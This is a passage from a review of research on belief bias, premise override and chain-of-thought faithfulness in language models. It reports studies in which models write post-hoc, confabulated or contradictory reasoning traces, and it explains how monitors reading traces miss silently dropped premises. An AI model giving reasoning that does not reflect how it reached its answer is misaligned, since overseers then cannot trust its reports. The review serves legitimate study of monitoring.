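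For the last column, Maraia and colleagues paired each argument with an abstract version that had letters in place of the content words. They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to take a model's activations for an argument about flowers and water and predict suitable activations for its version about X and Y. At test time, the model processes the argument once, and the Abstractors compute their predictions from its activations. The model then processes the argument again while the experimenters blend those predictions into five or six of its middle layers, more strongly towards the end of the text.

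The improvement is large and carries over to languages that the Abstractors never saw in training. The average score across the six models in the study rose from 48 to 86 in languages such as French and Chinese, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. But the method probably doesn't work only by removing content. If it did, a model should judge the altered arguments about as well as it judges arguments about letters, but in English all six models judged the altered arguments better, by 4% to 17%.

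The training method suggests why, since it pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The Abstractors could therefore learn to classify arguments as valid or invalid and feed the result to the model. All the problems come from 24 logical forms, so the test arguments would mostly have had forms that also appeared in training. This makes the Abstractors a useful repair for syllogisms, but weaker evidence that the models already had a purely logical way of reasoning that only needed to be separated from content.

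### Longer reasoning and newer models

Newer models let users set how much written reasoning they do. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,000 Japanese syllogisms that were valid but had unbelievable conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano got 69.2% right with minimal reasoning effort and 98.8% with medium effort. GPT-5-mini got 99.7% with medium effort, and the older GPT-4o got 79.5%. Two Claude 3 models from early 2024 rejected most of these valid arguments, getting only 20% and 7% right.

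Every correct answer in this test is "yes", so a model that accepted every argument would score 100%. A higher score could therefore reflect either better logic or a greater readiness to agree. The results do show that more reasoning stopped GPT-5-nano from rejecting valid arguments because of their conclusions. Qwen3-32B scored above 99% with or without its thinking mode, which fits its small content effect in the English experiments.

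Evidence from a related task covers more models. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave models statements that ranked familiar things, such as US states by population, and asked about pairs that the statements compared only indirectly. The models had to answer from the statements, which sometimes reversed the real order. When they answered directly, they were more accurate with the true order than with the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. When they could use up to 1,024 tokens to reason, their accuracy on the reversed orders rose in 98 of the 110. Comparisons that needed more linking statements also needed more tokens.

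Rising accuracy does not mean that the effect disappeared in all 98 cases. But Russin and colleagues also have evidence that, at least on this task, the written steps let the model reach an answer that depended on the premises. When they erased the direction that encodes the familiar order in Qwen3-32B, the model's direct answers from memory got worse, but its answers after reasoning did not. Disabling 32 components that read the relevant statements harmed the answers after reasoning but not the direct answers.

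Russin and colleagues add that the 1983 participants showed belief bias even while reasoning aloud from the premises, so content can also disturb the reasoning itself. The argument about cows and birds shows this in a model. More reasoning steps help when each one goes back to the premises, but they also give the model more chances to bring in an outside fact.

More reasoning does not reduce every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models on six other biases, including anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and the framing effect, allowing up to 8,192 reasoning tokens. No model's bias reliably declined as it reasoned for longer. But *DERELAB* (2026) reports that thinking mode suppressed confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B on problems about revising conclusions in light of exceptions. The results may differ because a model can solve syllogisms and rule-based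 problems by writing out a procedure that settles the answer, but has no such procedure for deciding how far an irrelevant number has influenced an estimate.

Belief bias in syllogisms is mostly a problem of older and smaller models, and of models that answer without reasoning. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B still showed a clear bias of 10 to 15 points, and the larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3-32B showed a smaller one. Mistral-7B's score hardly improved when it reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6 showed almost no bias. No published syllogism test seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026 yet. Small models from 2025 already do well, so errors on three-line arguments would be surprising from the strongest models when they reason first. How they judge such arguments without written reasoning is harder to guess.

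A model can judge a syllogism correctly and still explain its verdict wrongly. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) scored GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano on their verdicts and explanations. When the terms were long strings of random symbols, all of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but 25 of them came with wrong explanations. Belief bias cannot have caused these errors, because there are no beliefs about random symbols. An overseer who trusted the explanations because the verdicts were always correct would have accepted all 25 wrong ones.

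## Premises that contradict what a model knows

A model can judge a syllogism using only the premises and the conclusion, but other requests also need outside knowledge. If a lawyer asks a model to suppose that a client never signed a contract, the model has to set aside what it knows about the signature and still use what it knows about contracts. It can go wrong by ignoring the premise or by also discarding facts that the premise doesn't affect.

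### One changed fact among many

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, study both failures with questions that take two steps, or hops. For example, if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris, which the question does not mention, and then use the stated location of Paris instead of the real one:

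Eiffel Tower → Paris → Italy

A model that ignores the premise answers "France". Its reasoning might be that the tower is in Paris and Paris is in France. Both statements are true of the real world, so someone who checks the facts will find no mistake.

Suppose a model is told that New York is in Canada, then asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The correct answer is still France, but a model that overapplies the premise answers "Canada", losing the link between the tower and Paris.

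Yamin and colleagues asked commercial models yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would get 50% right. They tested GPT-4o with and without step-by-step prompting, GPT-5 in thinking mode, and a copy of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 worked examples.

| The stated premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
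| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%, or about 90% after fine-tuning |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50%, slightly higher after fine-tuning |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

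The result for contradictory premises is less clear because some of the answers counted as errors may come from a different view of what the premise changes. Someone can accept that rain expands deserts and still think that rain is bad for cacti, because the premise does not cancel the other effects of rain. The direct prompt also invited the models to "extrapolate beyond the given context".

Yamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a second experiment by training small Transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts. The models learned single links, then learned to combine two links they had never seen combined. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed link. The change affected the first hop in a third of the questions, affected the second hop in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

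The models soon learned the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise named. This works for the question about Paris and Italy, where the premise contains the answer, but fails for the one about New York and Canada. Accuracy on irrelevant premises stayed low throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a different task, in which the models wrote out both hops with no changed facts, reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning itself was not the problem. When the researchers instead mixed questions with changed links into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. Small networks can therefore learn when to apply a premise, but a little fine-tuning may teach them only to copy it.

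The commercial models mostly had the opposite problem and kept to stored facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train the models for factual accuracy, but they did not test this explanation.

### New information against an earlier answer

A premise can also conflict with something the model has just concluded. The *DERELAB* benchmark tests this with defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception turns up. In a simplified example, the prompt states that kitylus normally float and that a certain object is a kitylu, so the model concludes that the object floats. The prompt then adds that this object is an exception. The benchmark uses invented words to keep models from answering from memory, so the "prior belief" is the model's own previous answer rather than something it learned in training.

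*DERELAB* defines the bias gap by looking at cases where the model's last answer was "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting information − accuracy after defeating information

On problems about default rules, GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time after supporting information and 3.5% of the time after defeating information, a gap of 93.5 percentage points. The benchmark also has problems about inheritance, in which members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. Testing nine models, one of them both with and without thinking mode, gave ten results for each kind of problem, or 20 in total. One result could not be included in the main test because GPT-5-mini made no errors after supporting information. Of the other 19, 17 showed a statistically significant bias.

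Like the gap between congruent and incongruent syllogisms, this gap doesn't show why a model answers as it does. "Yes" normally remains the right answer after supporting information and becomes wrong after defeating information. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have a gap of 1, whether it was sticking to a belief, repeating itself or failing to understand exceptions.

Thinking mode reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 0.670 to 0.008. Accuracy rose from 31% to 87% after defeating information but fell from 98% to 88% after supporting information. On inheritance problems, the gap shrank from 0.295 to 0.065.

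One model, Gemma-4-MoE, seemed to have no bias on default rules, with a gap of −0.007. The benchmark normally asks whether the conclusion still holds and then whether the new information strengthened or weakened it. Reversing the questions produced a gap of 0.259. *DERELAB* treats the original result as an artefact of question order. It seems safer to conclude that the model's bias depends on the order, since neither order is the natural one.

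GPT-5-mini correctly said that defeating information weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but it gave the right answer about the conclusion itself in only 20% of those cases. An overseer who saw the model acknowledge the new information could easily assume that it had acted on it. (A person can sensibly say that evidence weakens a conclusion without giving the conclusion up, but in this benchmark the exceptions settle the matter.)

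### Familiar problems with an altered condition

Models may also replace an unusual problem with the well-known one it resembles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 variants of classic puzzles. In one variant, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle.

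Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in such traces. In some, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition until it finds a reading that fits the familiar problem, as with the rabbits. In others, it treats the condition as the user's mistake. One prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. The model may also attend to only part of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent part.

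Long reasoning often made this worse. These are the percentages of altered puzzles that models solved:

| | Ordinary model or mode | Reasoning model or mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 |

The maths results are less reliable, because three of the six sample maths problems in the paper have faulty answers. In one, the task is to find all real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives 3 and −1. But x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 gets no credit. Another key gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84, and a third problem requires a least value that does not exist. A model would therefore have good reason to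 suspect an error in these problems.

Jang and colleagues also tried telling Qwen3-32B that the problems contained no typos and that it had to follow the conditions as written. The most effective of three such hints raised its score from 30% to 43% on altered problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Stopping its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised the score to 51%, but the same limit cut its score on the original AIME problems from 73% to 29%. A short limit leaves the model less time both to drift towards the familiar version of a problem and to solve hard problems.

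Newer models still make this kind of mistake when they answer without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday.

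Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 85% of the real riddles but only 51% of the altered ones. The 100 people in the study solved 51% of the real riddles and 81% of the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 91% used a trick that the riddle did not need. To find out which riddles a model had memorised, the researchers gave it the first 40% of each and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on riddles they had memorised and worse on the altered versions of those riddles.

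In these results, models erred by answering too quickly, whereas Jang and colleagues found that longer reasoning caused the errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) supports the more recent pattern. It tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle whose well-known answer is to switch doors. In the variant it is better not to switch, but several models still recommended switching. Across the study's altered probability puzzles, the models that wrote no chain of thought did worst. Reasoning models may have improved since early 2025, or the puzzles Jang and colleagues used may have been unusually easy to overthink. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

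Changed facts can also lower accuracy without the model falling back on the original answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, then asked questions that required reasoning from the text. All nine models did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse when the answer depended on the invented details, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the real-world fact. More reasoning did not remove the difference for GPT-OSS-20B, whose overall gap was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

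That result counts against the idea that models usually recite from memory instead of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about premise override, because a text in which every name is new contains few cues to the original. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, accuracy was lowest with about half of them changed, and it partly recovered as the text became wholly fictitious. A mixture of familiar and altered facts, as in the question about Paris, seems harder for models than a completely unfamiliar world.

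### When prior knowledge is a fair objection

Some psychologists think that research on reasoning has been too quick to call the use of prior knowledge an error. On the probabilistic view, which Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater developed and which Evans and David Over largely share, people reason from degrees of belief. They treat "if p, then q" as being about as probable as q is when p is true, written P(q | p). The probability of q is then

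P(q) = P(q | p) × P(p) + P(q | not p) × P(not p)

One rule in the belief-judgment experiments is that if a child is happy, it cries. A reader might put the probability that a happy child cries at 0.1. If the reader is certain that this child is happy, P(p) is 1 and the second term is zero, so the probability that the child is crying is 0.1. The argument is valid, but it gives the reader no reason to believe its conclusion, and the reader can consistently say that the child is probably not crying.

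A similar defence applies to altered puzzles. People who write out a famous puzzle with one odd condition have often made a mistake, so a model may be right to suspect one. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this argument for riddles. If nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, it is statistically rational to look for one. They reply that, whether or not this is called rational, the models did not check whether the problem they were given needed a trick. Their reply seems right for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, because the premises are plausible and the literal answer works. The defence is stronger when a condition is strange enough to suggest a mistake.

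Fact-checking is useful, but it can lead a model to answer the wrong question. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) told ten models that the user believed a claim, then asked whether the user believed it. The correct answer was always "yes", whether or not the claim was true. With the verb "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The difference was 50 points with "vaguely remember", while with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

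A language model sorted 9,000 of the traces by their main strategy, and 43% mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those traces led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To find out whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added instructions about it. These are the average accuracies on false claims for four verbs such as "believe" and "think":

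| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check facts | 56.8% |
| Checking facts is not the model's job | 80.7% |

All three instructions mentioned that the question was about the user's stated belief, which probably made the task clearer. This may explain why accuracy rose even when the models were allowed to check facts, and it may account for some of the improvement when they were forbidden to. Either way, the models could do the task much better than they did at first.

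These results support the standard reply to the probabilistic defence, which is that the defence fails when the reader is explicitly told to assume the premises. In the example about the child, the reader is then supposing that P(q | p) and P(p) are both 1, which makes P(q) 1 as well. The reader can answer correctly while still doubting that happy children cry.

The instruction to accept a premise leaves more open when the answer needs outside knowledge, because it does not specify which other facts to keep fixed. For example, a model might be told that Paris is in Italy and asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The French built the tower for an exhibition in Paris in 1889. If Paris had always been in Italy, they might have built it in Lyon, and "France" could be right. A model that reasoned this way would have accepted the premise and disagreed about its consequences, while one that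 answered "France" because Paris is in France would have ignored the premise. An overseer would need the reasoning to distinguish these cases because the answer is the same in both.

### Open and silent rejection

A model may reject a premise explicitly in its trace or drop it without comment. One trace from Nguyen and Salim's study shows an explicit rejection. The user supposed that a pope had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. The model wrote that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, called the statement false, and answered that the user did not suppose it. An overseer can see at once that the model answered a question about history instead of one about what the user supposed.

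When a model openly rejects a premise, the overseer can also decide who is right. For example, if the model writes that a condition must be a typo, the user can confirm the condition or correct it. The faulty maths problems show why an overseer should not treat every such objection as a failure. It is probably most useful for the model to state its doubt about a suspicious premise and then answer the question as written.

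When a model silently drops a premise, the trace reads like an ordinary answer to the question. A monitor that searches for words such as "typo" or "incorrect" will miss the dropped premise in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and Paris is in France" because the trace contains no objection. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) points out that answers to open-ended counterfactual questions can sound plausible while drifting from the premise. Such questions often have no single correct answer that would expose the drift.

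Belief bias may often affect an answer without showing in the trace. In Nguyen and Salim's study, traces that did not mainly check facts still gave the wrong answer to 24% of the questions about false claims. These traces accounted for about 30% of the errors, if fact-checking was as common for false claims as it was overall. Some of them contained hardly any reasoning, so they gave an overseer little to read.

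A trace can reflect a problem's altered conditions early on and still end in a wrong answer. Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the altered conditions. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 96% of the puzzle traces passed, but only 37% of the answers were right. They also compared each paragraph of the maths traces with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the later paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution. An overseer therefore needs to check that the model still uses the altered conditions at the step that determines the answer.

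A model can also object openly in its trace without explaining how it reached its answer. *ReverseMath* (2026), which reverses maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity, gives an example whose correct answer is −1. The model correctly calculates 100 − 101 = −1. It then objects that a number of feet cannot be negative, writes 100 − |−1| = 20, and gives 20 as its answer. In fact, 100 − |−1| is 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. An overseer can see from the trace why the model rejected −1, but not where the 20 came from.

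## Traces that follow an answer already formed

A model's answer may come from belief rather than from its written steps, much as the 20 seems to have come from the original maths problem. A model that leans towards "invalid" on reading the whale argument might then write a trace that defends this answer. The serial account predicts this, and people did the same when experimenters gave them a solution to justify. To test this, researchers need to know what the model would have answered before it reasoned, and what happens to the trace when they change that answer.

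### Finding the answer before the reasoning

The oldest method is to interrupt the model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence, asked for an answer, and treated later sentences as post-hoc if they no longer changed it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did the same with newer models. Averaged over several kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of traces, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after its last change. But an interruption forces the model to produce an answer, so it cannot show whether the model already had one.

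Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer in the model's activations instead. They tested five small non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement fitted a description of the order of three things.

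Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written a word. They then let it reason and answer 500 training questions, sorted the recordings by the final answer, and averaged each group. Like the validity direction of Bertolazzi and colleagues, the probe's direction is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

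For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between w and the activations at the colon, and a high score predicts "yes". The options (A) and (B) appeared in random order, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. Cox and colleagues measured the probe's accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a question the model later answers "yes" gets a higher score than one it answers "no". An AUC of .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On anachronisms and social questions, the AUC was above .98 for all five models.

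The probe must have predicted most of Gemma 2 2B's mistakes on the anachronism questions, as well as its correct answers. Its AUC was .997, whereas a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored roughly .8, because the model got just 77% of the questions right. The result would mean little if the probe had detected only the features of a question that make one answer correct, since those are enough to predict the answers of a reliable model.

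### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether this direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of the direction to its activations x, at one layer, for every token it wrote:

x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was largest for the two biggest models. The control also flipped some answers, at a rate that tended to level off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce once a model can no longer reason.

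GPT-5-mini then judged the traces that had led to flipped answers. It assessed whether each trace contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from what the model had written. These are its verdicts on a random sample of 200:

| | Answer follows | Answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | 5 (sound) | 40 (non-entailment) |
| **At least one false premise** | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

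In one confabulation, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. In a case of non-entailment, a model read that a jeep was older than a wagon and a sports car older than the jeep. It correctly deduced that the sports car was older than the wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest. (The five "sound" traces are probably errors by the judge, because every answer in the sample was wrong. When it judged the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.)

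Cox and colleagues argue that the confabulations show intact reasoning, since the model has to choose a falsehood that suits the conclusion. They also take non-entailment as evidence that the answer can change without the trace leading to the new answer. The first argument seems right for the traces it describes, but more than half of the sample showed both confabulation and non-entailment, and such traces became more common as the steering grew stronger, so many answers may have flipped because the model's reasoning broke down.

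The argument from non-entailment has a different weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. They kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have influenced the answer word directly. Stopping the steering just before the answer would test this, but they left that for later work.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents an answer. When the researchers converted it into the words it made most likely, "impossible" appeared for anachronisms in several models, among many meaningless fragments. The direction may instead be an early signal that something is impossible, from which the answer usually follows. This possibility is more worrying for belief bias, because an argument's validity should not depend on whether walking whales seem impossible.

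### Early answers that later change

An early answer might survive whatever the model writes next, or the trace might still overturn it. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers and replaced the trace in two ways. In the removal test, they put three dots in its place. In the wrong-trace test, GPT-5 made small edits to the model's own trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, along with the average change in accuracy from reasoning:

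| | AUC of the probe | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by removal | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | .99 to 1.00 | 1 point | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social questions | .99 to 1.00 | none | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | .81 to .96 | 9 points | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Ordering | .69 to .88 | 10 points | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Removing the trace changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models rarely needed the trace to reach their answers. But a wrong trace changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfectly accurate. A model can therefore form an answer early and still change it after reading its own trace, so an overseer should not assume that such a model ignores its written steps.

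The removal test and the probe sometimes give conflicting results. Removal changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers about ordering, though the probe predicted them poorly (.69). A model given only dots can still work out an answer when it has to give one, so an unchanged answer does not show that it was formed before the reasoning. With Gemma 2 9B on sports, the probe predicted answers well (.96), but removal changed 52% of them. The dots may have confused that model, which got 78% right when asked to answer without reasoning.

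### Tasks where the trace does the work

On some problems, models seem not to have an answer before they start reasoning. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles that required working through rules to choose among several candidates. It solved 98.7% of them with written steps. A probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance (18.0%). The probe could have missed a signal in another form, but Llama-3.1-8B also performed at chance level on such puzzles without reasoning and got 51% right with it.

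Difficulty also matters within a single model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the activations up to each point in the trace, and compared them with a monitor that read the trace up to the same point. On MMLU, an exam that mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the monitor could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both began near chance.

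The researchers also compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved as the trace went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the science questions, so the written steps on the science questions kept pace with what the model had worked out. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, which suggests that some of its written reasoning lagged behind its answers even on hard questions.

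Reasoning models may depend more on their traces in general. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much weaker except on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than the control did. But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often predict, before a reasoning model began its trace, whether the model would use a tool. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new decision in its trace. A choice between two actions may be easier to settle in advance than the answer to a science question.

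A successful early prediction does not prove that the reasoning is post-hoc. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may weigh the alternatives and then return to its first answer. In their tests, reasoning models changed their initial answer in 24% of cases and ordinary chat models in 25%, while models trained to imitate a stronger model's traces did so in 65%. The low rates fit both rationalisation and checking an answer that was already right.

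A probe that reads activations partway through a trace may also detect an option the model is about to name and later reject, rather than its final answer. Han and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. Their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions, however, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate, so the problem does not affect every probe. It should matter less for a probe at the colon, where the model is about to start reasoning rather than name an option.

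An early answer does not make the trace unfaithful. A model might combine the premises that whales are mammals and that mammals walk in its layers, settle on "valid", and then write down those same two steps. The trace would be post-hoc but would still describe how the model reached its answer.

Written reasoning cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-7B from 42 points to 15. For belief bias, this is the best evidence that traces can overturn early answers. The drop could not have been so large if an answer based on believability had been final before the trace began.

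### Belief in the trace and in the use of the trace

The 15 points that remained could come from biased traces or from a biased reading of good ones. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate these with the rules of probability. For a question Q, a trace R and an answer A,

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that trace, and the second is the probability that it gives that answer after writing it. A prior belief B could affect both:

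P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Nobody can observe B, so Wan and colleagues estimated it from the probabilities the model gave each option when it answered without reasoning. They called a belief strong if one option had nearly all the probability. Most of their analysis concerns Mistral-7B on everyday knowledge questions. When its belief was strong, the model wrote shorter traces that said more for its favoured answer and less against the others, and these traces more often supported the answer it had started with. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information so that it supports an existing belief, would produce this pattern. The content of the trace also had less bearing on the final answer when the belief was strong.

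These are correlations, and a model may be confident because a question is easy, in which case a short trace with little about the alternatives is reasonable. Wan and colleagues have better evidence on the second factor, because they also gave models traces that another model had written in support of a different answer. OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's traces 78% of the time when its own belief was weak but 50% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83% and 51%. The researchers used only traces that seemed sufficient to settle the question, but some of these would have been wrong, and a model was right to ignore those.

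A belief can change the trace even when it does not determine the answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models guess the answer to each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared the guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two. In its trace, it correctly counted three, then wrote "Wait" and began to doubt the count. Across three models and three sets of problems, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where guesses and reasoning disagreed most than for the other half.

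Harder questions do not seem to explain this, because the models took about equally long to reach their first complete answer in both halves, and the extra text came afterwards. Dang and colleagues also changed the guesses directly by training a model on statements of the right or wrong count for particular words. Compared with training on statements about other words, wrong statements lengthened the traces from 356 to 455 tokens, and right statements shortened them from 601 to 412.

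In another test, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This cut the text that followed by 31% to 54%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The model seems to reread the question when deciding whether to continue, which revives its initial guess. This resembles the conflict between guess and reasoning that the parallel account predicts. Reasoning usually overrode the guess, at least for DeepSeek-R1, whose guesses about letter counts were right 56% of the time, compared with 99% for its reasoned answers.

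Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. With thinking mode on, it still did so in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the prompt. In one trace, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, began a thought with "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe", and moved on. Each consideration was sensible, but the model never used the deciding premise, that the car has to be at the car wash.

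Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before it gave its recommendation. The second model read "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. These 15 included five of the six responses that recommended driving. The sample is small, but the usual answer seems to have been present even when reasoning overturned it.

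### The same answer to opposite questions

A single trace may look fine even when it justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) exposed such cases in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Answering "yes" to both, or "no" to both, is a contradiction.

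In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered "no". For the reverse question, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

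Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model generally favored on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

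Some of these contradictions may arise because rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls, and different facts can legitimately lead to different answers. Among the models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved changed facts alone, such as two release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, the model kept its facts and changed only the argument, as with the salt flat, and faulty recall cannot explain those. This isn't belief bias, because the models lean towards a word, "yes" or "no", rather than towards a believable conclusion. But it shows that a model can produce a plausible argument for either answer, and someone who read only one of the two traces would have little reason to doubt the argument.

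### Four ways belief can enter a trace

Suppose a model's disbelief in walking whales leads it to call the whale argument invalid. The trace could accommodate that answer in at least four ways:

| | What the model writes before "invalid" | Is the trace sound? | Could it be faithful? | What can a reader see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open appeal to fact** | Whales swim and have no legs, so the conclusion is false. | No | Yes | The belief itself, given as a reason |
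| **Unstated premise** | The first premise is about land mammals. Whales live in the sea, so it does not apply to them. | No | Partly | A restriction that is missing from the given premises |
| **Conclusion that does not follow** | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals. This leaves open whether whales walk. | No | Only if the model really made this mistake | A faulty step, but no belief |
| **Answer that departs from the reasoning** | All mammals walk, and whales are mammals. So whales walk, and the conclusion follows. | Yes | Not as an account of this answer | A contradiction, but no cause |

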